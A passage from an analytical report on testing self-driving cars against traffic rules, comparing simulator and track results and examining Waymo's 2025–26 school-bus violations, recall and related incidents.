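| Unsafe | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track result matched the simulation in 19 of the 23 runs. The physical car failed in 5 of the 8 runs where the simulated car had failed (62.5%), hitting the dummy once, and passed in 14 of the 15 where the simulated car had passed (93.3%).

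Simulated passes seem to predict track results better than simulated failures do, but false confidence could still be the bigger problem because passes are so much more common. If the same rates applied to all 1,294 cases, the 26 or so that failed in simulation would produce about 16 unsafe runs on the track, and the 1,268 that passed would produce about 85. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, since ten of the 15 track runs of simulated passes came from borderline cases. But the clearly safe cases had only five track runs, and five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. So the experiment supports using a simulator to find dangerous scenes, but gives little information about how safe the remaining scenes are.

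The researchers also left out a group of simulated failures in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them. Nobody knows how many of those failures would also have happened on the track.

Results varied widely between track runs of the same case. In one case, the closest distance was 4.8 m in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m on the track. In the case with the unexpected failure, the car came within 1.9 m of the dummy in one run and stayed more than 5 m away in the other two.

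The test's distance-based oracle can miss traffic violations. Before the collision, the car braked and then repeatedly crept forward while the pedestrian hesitated. A car that did this but kept its distance would pass the test, though it could still break Washington's law by not staying stopped. The measured distance is also an unreliable measure of danger because it is taken from the car's centre, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but only 0.95 m from the side. The collision occurred at a measured distance of 2.06 m, while in another run the car came within 1.58 m without touching the dummy.

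Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that rate, 50 pairs in 50 different scenes would take 25 days to set up but only two days to drive. The second run in each pair adds little work, unless the emergency needs extra equipment such as an ambulance.

### A model car in mixed reality

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) examines why results from simulated and physical tests differ. It compares a model car's ordinary driving on indoor tracks with a full simulation and two hybrids. In the vehicle-in-the-loop hybrid, the physical car moves around the room but receives only simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality hybrid, it receives real sensor data with simulated objects added.

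The tests covered two driving agents. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other is a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Agent and scene | Physical car | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
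| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation showed the camera network failing at the bend when the physical car did not, and it missed the network's failures in the unfamiliar room. It also missed every failure of the modular system. When the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs at the bend, both in simulation and on the physical car. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the simulated depth sensor had made too easy.

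Mixed reality matched the physical car's failure count in every row. The counts are small, and the full simulation might have done better with more realistic graphics. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily as large.

Mixed reality would suit paired tests because a tester could add a child or an ambulance to the camera image without endangering anyone. But the placement of added objects needs checking. With one obstacle straight ahead at 1.6 m, the overlap between the real and simulated outlines was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two obstacles side by side at that distance, it was 0.29, partly because the alignment was worse towards the edges of the image, where an ambulance passing the car would appear.

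### A shuttle bus at a stop sign

Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, tested a planner in simulation and on a full-size university shuttle bus. The planner scores each road user's right of way from −1 (must give way) to 1 (absolute priority). A vehicle at a stop sign scores −1, while one at a yield sign scores slightly below zero because it may go first if there is room. The planner then predicts how road users will respond to each other, expecting those with higher scores to be more assertive.

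In two simulated runs, two vehicles approached a junction with the same starting positions and speeds, but the yield sign was on a different road in each run. The ego vehicle slowed down and gave way when the sign was on its own road, and went first when the sign was on the other. The runs are well matched for testing whether the planner responds to the sign, although neither includes an emergency.

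The bus drove through a real junction with stop signs on two of the four approaches, but it never repeated the yield-sign test. Shu and colleagues show one drive of about 12 seconds, in which the bus stops at the sign, waits for an oncoming car and a pedestrian, and then moves slowly until more pedestrians have crossed. They don't give the number of runs. They also simulated a two-way stop but don't compare the simulation with the bus's drive. The drive shows that the planner can control a full-size vehicle, but one success is little evidence of how often the planner would fail.

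### Why the results differ

Simulator and track results often differ because of perception. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are difficult or expensive to simulate accurately. A simulator can therefore be good enough for testing a planner but not for testing whether the car will detect a pedestrian.

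The driving agent itself may also change. Engineers often compress a neural network so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely. The compressed network can behave differently from the one they tested, so they run the simulations again.

Errors in simulated steering and braking can be uneven. In the model-car experiment, the simulated car's turning circle was 45% too tight on left turns but only 14% too tight on right turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. The simulated car's braking distance was only 12% too short, but the car was also about a third slower in that test, so the error in the brakes may be larger than the 12% difference suggests. On Fremont's track, the physical car turned less sharply than the simulated one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly account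 for a slight uphill slope.

Small timing errors can change whether a car passes a test when it has barely enough room to stop. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds moves the car 2.8 m closer to the pedestrian. Such errors could have arisen in the tests by Fremont and colleagues, who ran Apollo on different computers in the simulator and the car. They also had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended, because the platform couldn't start it automatically.

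Track tests share the simulator's problem of unresponsive road users, because the pedestrian dummy also follows a programmed path. Even if simulator and track results agreed perfectly, they wouldn't show how the car and a real pedestrian would respond to each other.

### Identical runs with different results

Paired tests rely on simulators to repeat a scene exactly, but some simulators don't. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA between runs with the same starting conditions and events. A test is called "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. The rate in *Machine Learning-based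 Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) was 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible reasons for the same test of a small mobile robot to give different results: rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, delays in messages between programs, and variation in how long the robot's neural network takes to respond.

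Fremont and colleagues found similar variation in Apollo. They simulated each of four track runs five times, using the pedestrian's actual timing from that run. They measured the largest deviation between two drives in position or time, with 1 meaning one metre or one second. The simulated drives differed from the track run by 5 to 11 on average, and from each other by 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences between simulated drives came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

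*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in more than one simulator and prioritizing cases where the results agree. This can filter out faults peculiar to one simulator, but not errors that the simulators share. In the model-car experiment, for example, the full simulation and the vehicle-in-the-loop test used the same simulated images, and the camera network failed every run at the bend in both, but the physical car passed every time.

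A simple check for paired tests is to run the ordinary scene twice before adding the emergency. If the verdict differs between the two ordinary runs in 10% of scenes, a similar rate of disagreement between ordinary and emergency runs is no evidence that the emergency affects the verdict.

### When the error differs between the two runs of a pair

A tester might hope that simulator errors cancel out in a paired test because they affect both runs. Let ρₙ and ρₑ be the car's margins in the simulated ordinary and emergency runs, and let gₙ and gₑ be the amounts by which the margins change on the track. The difference between the runs on the track is then

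(ρₑ + gₑ) − (ρₙ + gₙ) = (ρₑ − ρₙ) + (gₑ − gₙ).

The simulated difference carries over only if gₑ equals gₙ.

Braking error often violates this condition, because the error in stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 3.5 m/s² but the real one manages only 3.15 m/s², 10% less. The real car needs an extra 3.1 m to stop from 50 km/h and an extra 6.9 m from 75 km/h. If the simulated car stops 5 m short of the limit behind the school bus both times, the real car would stop 1.9 m short of it on the ordinary trip and 1.9 m past it on the faster trip with the sick passenger. Urgency would have no effect on compliance in the simulation, but on the road the car would break the rule only on the urgent trip. If the car approached at the same speed in both runs, the braking error would cancel out.

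Perception errors are more likely to cancel out between the ordinary and emergency runs on urgent trips, because the car sees the same bus and the same child in both. They are less likely to cancel out with an ambulance, because the car has to recognise the flashing lights or siren only in the emergency run. Nearby drivers also react to a real ambulance, for example by braking or pulling over. If the simulated drivers ignore it, the emergency run may be unrealistic even though the ordinary run is accurate.

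In the fallen-tree test, the car drives straight in the ordinary run but has to swerve in the emergency run. A steering error like the one in the model car's left turns would therefore affect mainly the emergency run.

Timing errors can differ between normal and emergency tests if the emergency gives the agent more to process. For example, a language model may take longer to answer when the prompt describes a medical emergency and a conflict between rules. A simulator that pauses until the agent responds would hide this delay, but a real car would keep moving during it.

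The model-car results show how misleading it can be to compare two scenes in simulation. Moving the obstacles from the straights to the bend raised the camera network's failure rate from 0% to 100% in simulation but did not change it on the physical car. With the modular system, the failure rate stayed the same in simulation but rose from 0% to 50% on the physical car. Neither scene contained an emergency.

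In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run matched tests in simulation and reality and publish the full table of passes and failures. To apply this to a pair of rule-compliance scenes, one ordinary and one emergency, a tester would run both scenes in both settings. If the tester takes only the emergency scene to the track, a failure there could come from the emergency or from the move to a physical car.

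### What approval tests cover

Under the new UN regulation, manufacturers must validate their simulators. The UN's guidelines on validation methods cover how to assess simulation tools. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to turn such guidelines into measurable limits, so that testers know how much difference between simulator and track results is acceptable for a particular claim.

For paired tests, those limits would need to cover emergency scenes as well as ordinary ones. A close match between simulator and track at pedestrian crossings would be weak evidence that the simulator can predict whether the car makes way for an ambulance. Requiring cars to obey traffic rules doesn't guarantee that anyone will test emergency scenes like this, where traffic rules can conflict, since a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance with each rule separately in ordinary scenes.

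Britain's draft safety principles don't settle such conflicts. An examiner who tested a car by placing an ambulance behind it at a red light would have to look up the correct response in the Highway Code.

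## What happened on public roads

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, even after Waymo updated their software to prevent it. Federal filings and the cameras on Austin's buses document the case in unusual detail. The cars had a rule about school buses, but some broke it because a second rule interfered, and one broke it after a human gave it a wrong answer.

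### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along the bus's left side, past its extended stop arm (a folding stop sign). The car passed close to the children on the way.

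According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. The car may well have been unable to detect the stop arm from the side street, but it then drove along the whole left side of the bus, where the arm was.

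A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had only this one report, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo cars had also passed school buses illegally in Austin. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who do this. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymo cars, and the district's police found the violations only when the Atlanta news prompted a review of the footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reported 19 violations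 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem, but Waymo did not agree.

Another complaint in the letter was that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. However, Waymo installed the update on its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, and the latest of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to NewsNation. The cars involved may still have had the old software, so these five violations don't establish that the update failed.

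On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It owns all of them and had already updated them, so none had to be taken to a garage.

### The second rule

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

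These features were not new. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the new predictions caused it to wrongly classify the car as blocking somebody. The update to one component therefore changed which of two existing rules the car acted on.

Waymo says that after the fix, its software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out.

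A car that passed a school-bus test in July could therefore have failed the same test in September, even though nobody had changed the school-bus rule, so the tester would have to repeat the test for every release. The scene also matters. With one parked bus and an otherwise empty road, the software might never classify the car as blocking anyone, and the car would wait as it should. A better test would run the scene twice, once with a public bus pulling up behind the car and once without. The car should wait both times. An ambulance behind the car would be a harder case, and someone would first have to decide what the car should do.

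The fault doesn't account for every known violation. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven either led to no citation or had some other cause. Atlanta schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Any before the August release must have had a different cause.

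The Atlanta video may not show this fault. Waymo's first known case happened on the same day, 22 September, but the recall report describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA describes one that stopped.

### Violations after the fix

On 1 December, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, a district official says in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. This was the clearest early sign that the update had not solved the problem. The car had plenty of time to stop, so the exception for cars too close to brake doesn't apply.

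In early December the district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Another two or three violations followed, according to Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A parking lot is a reasonable place to check whether a car recognises different makes of bus, but it is less suitable for reproducing the fault in the recall report, because that fault depended on predictions about other traffic.

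By mid-January the district's total had reached 24. If all five additional violations happened after 17 November, they were spread over about eight weeks, perhaps three of them school holidays. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, a little over five school weeks would have produced about eight violations. When the average is eight, chance alone gives five or fewer about 19% of the time. The update may have helped, but these numbers aren't enough to show that it did.

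### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

One of the later violations would have happened however the rules were ranked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but has no enforcement powers, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no median. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

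The stationary Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past in the meantime. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and nobody was hurt.

The drive broke Texas law but would have been legal in Washington State, where oncoming drivers don't have to stop on a road with three or more lanes. A simulator test built from this incident would need a different expected answer for each state.

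Several things had to go wrong before the car passed the bus, and they call for different tests.

| Link | What happened | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the lights | The car stopped, but the software asked for confirmation | Run the scene with the signals on and off, in varied light and traffic |
| The remote answer | The worker wrongly replied "No" | Send recorded scenes to remote workers during normal shifts and count their errors |
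| Acting on the answer | The car passed two extended stop arms | Repeat the scene with the replies "Yes", "No" and no reply at all |
| Software version | Waymo had finished installing the fix eight weeks earlier | Repeat all of these for each release |

A test of the rule alone would miss most of what happened. In a simulator that gives the planner the true state of the bus's signals, the software does not need to request human input, and the car waits. The test must also check whether the car stays stopped, because the cars in Atlanta and on East Oltorf Street both stopped at first. Hafezizadeh complained that Waymo's cars were treating school buses like stop signs.

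Mistakes by remote workers could cause regular violations even if the planner never broke the rule on its own. Suppose that a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, that its cars request remote help at 4% of them, and that the workers answer wrongly 1% of the time. If the cars always follow the answer and half of the wrong answers are a false "No", the fleet will illegally pass one bus a week on average.

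The obvious safeguard is to let remote workers tell the car to wait but not let them overrule a stop arm that its cameras can detect. However, a car that mistook a parked bus or a roadside sign for an active school bus would then stay stuck. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for deciding that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

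### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, says that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The public filing doesn't give the total. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

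Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

The word "majority" is hard to interpret because the periods before and after the fix have different lengths. About 13 weeks of the Austin school year had passed by 17 November 2025, and another 51 weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents (51/64) would have come after the fix. If 60% actually did, the weekly rate fell by more than half.

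But suppose the incidents stopped at the end of March, as Waymo's statement about citations might suggest. The later period would then be only 19 weeks long, and a constant rate would put 59% of the incidents in it (19/32). A share of 60% would mean that the November update had achieved nothing and that something else ended the violations in the spring. These calculations ignore holidays and changes in fleet size, but they show why NHTSA would need to publish dates and totals before anyone else could judge the fix.

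### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that Waymo was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers" (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

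By late January, Austin had reported 24 illegal passes and Atlanta nine, none of which led to a collision. That is reassuring, but the statistical limit for runs without a failure still allows a collision risk of up to about 9% per pass. The real risk is probably far lower, since the cars' systems for detecting people kept working, as Waymo notes in the recall report, but 33 passes are too few to demonstrate this.

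Human drivers break this law often. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Austin ISD had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it installed the cameras and now has a little over 7,000. The older figure can't come from the present camera system, so the two may not be comparable. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year nationally.

Waymo's 24 violations look tiny beside any of these, but its cars are also a tiny part of the traffic. A fair comparison divides violations by encounters. Let v be the number of violations and n the number of times a vehicle met a stopped school bus and had to wait, with W for Waymo and H for human drivers. Waymo does better if

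v_W / n_W < v_H / n_H.

Waymo's cars were better than the average driver only if their share of the vehicles that had to wait for an Austin school bus was larger than their share of the violations. With a school year of about 36 weeks, 7,000 violations a year is about 194 a week. Waymo's 1.5 a week in autumn 2025 was about 0.8% of that, so its cars would need to make up more than about 0.8% of those vehicles to be better than average. With the older figure of 10,000 violations a year, the threshold is about 0.5%.

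Nobody outside Waymo can check whether the cars reached that share. The number of robotaxis in the city isn't enough to work it out, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. The district's system doesn't record the total number of encounters either. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the system automatically forwards footage of what it classifies as violations, so vehicles that wait properly aren't counted.

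To judge Waymo's claim, an outsider would need:

- the number of times its cars met a school bus with active signals and had room to stop, with the date, the software version and the number of lanes
- the number of those encounters in which the car passed the bus, whether or not police issued a citation
- the same two numbers for human drivers on the same streets at the same hours, from cameras that also record vehicles that wait

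NHTSA's December letter to Waymo required the company to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. In a later investigation, NHTSA asked how often each vehicle had driven through a school zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the question but not the answer.

If Waymo's cars really have thousands of encounters a week, the company could resolve much of this with a few weeks of logs, which would be enough to measure quite a low violation rate. Three thousand independent encounters without a violation would put the rate below about one in 1,000. However, Peña may be counting moving buses and buses with their signals off as encounters, which would make the rate look lower than it is.

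Even if robotaxis had a better average record than human drivers, their faults would spread and be corrected differently. Austin's cameras reduced violations partly because drivers who received a fine stopped reoffending. In a robotaxi fleet, a software release can spread the same fault to thousands of cars within weeks, and a later release can remove it.

### A child in the road in Santa Monica

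On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road through the gap in front of it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

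Waymo says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says that its peer-reviewed model estimates a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, that impact would have carried more than five times the energy of the actual one (14²/6² ≈ 5.4).

The comparison covers only how well the car braked. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given that it was drop-off time and children and a crossing guard were nearby. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

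Those two miles per hour may have mattered. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, which on Waymo's figures is 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so at 15 mph the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her.

The car would have passed a rule-compliance test, because 17 mph was legal. The emergency did not bring two rules into conflict, since hard braking breaks no traffic rule. The principles proposed by D'Amato and colleagues would also have called for braking in lane, because the queue of vehicles occupied the oncoming lane. The collision therefore provides no evidence about whether Waymo's software would cross a solid line to avoid a person if the other lane were clear.

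The two federal accounts also differ on where the girl came from. NHTSA says she ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which used video from the school and the car, says she left a vehicle in a queue. The difference would affect a reconstruction, because a queue outside a school at half past eight would give the software stronger evidence that a child might appear than a single parked SUV would.

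### Dead traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the stalled cars blocked streets, that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that Waymo shut down the service. These figures need confirmation. The article also contradicts the NTSB's account of the 12 January incident by placing the Waymo car behind the school bus and saying the remote worker confirmed that no children were present.

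California's driver handbook tells drivers to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign in every direction, so a car that stops and then takes its turn breaks no rule. A pair of test runs for this case would use the same junction, with the light red in one run and dead in the other. The car should wait for green in the first run, and stop and then take its turn in the second.

Such a pair would still miss part of what happened in San Francisco. One car that hesitates at a dark signal for a minute does little harm, but dozens hesitating at neighbouring junctions block each other and everyone else, and any that need a remote worker have to queue for one. Only a test with many cars and a realistic number of remote workers could reveal this.

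### Robotaxis in the way of emergency vehicles

The 40-minute delay in San Francisco is one of two reported cases from 2025 and 2026 in which stationary robotaxis got in the way of an emergency vehicle. In the other, a self-driving car blocked an ambulance at a shooting in Austin. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer took over the car and drove it into a nearby parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. Two cases are far too few to show how often this happens.

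Neither report establishes why the cars did not move. The software may have failed to recognise the emergency vehicle, recognised it but found no lawful way to move, or been waiting for a reply from remote support. In Austin, the street was also a crime scene with police and bystanders on foot, and staying still is often the safest thing a car can do in that situation.

These cases are the reverse of the fault in Waymo's recall, in which cars at school buses moved to clear the way for a priority vehicle when they should have waited. With the ambulance, a car stood still when it should have cleared the way. A developer who repairs the school-bus fault by making the software less likely to move could make the ambulance problem worse. Nothing indicates that Waymo's November update did this, and its description of the remedy concerns only school buses. But a tester should run ambulance pairs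 before and after any such repair, as well as the school-bus scene that prompted it.

### Why these records are not paired tests

The records differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor. The city, road, direction of approach, surrounding traffic and software version all changed between the Atlanta incident and the one on East Oltorf Street. Comparing incidents before and after 17 November has the same weakness, because Waymo says the update included other changes to how its cars behave around school buses.

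The records are also selective. Austin's violations were discovered because the district had cameras on every bus and a video from another city prompted someone to look. Los Angeles schools told Blad that they had no documented incidents, which could mean that Waymo's cars drove better there or that nobody was recording them. Crashes are more likely to reach the authorities. Waymo had to report the Santa Monica collision under a standing federal order, but NHTSA acknowledges in its letter that some school-bus violations fall outside that order.

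None of the detailed accounts involves an urgent trip. The cars on East Oltorf Street and in Santa Monica were empty. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how many passengers were in the car during each incident, but not whether any of them were ill or in a hurry. So even a complete record of these violations couldn't show whether Waymo's software treats a medical emergency as a reason to pass a school bus.

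A tester who recreated East Oltorf Street as a pair of school-bus tests, one ordinary and one with a sick passenger, would need to keep the remote worker's answer the same in both. If the worker said "Yes" in the ordinary run and "No" in the emergency run, the car might pass the bus only in the emergency because of the changed answer rather than the passenger's illness.
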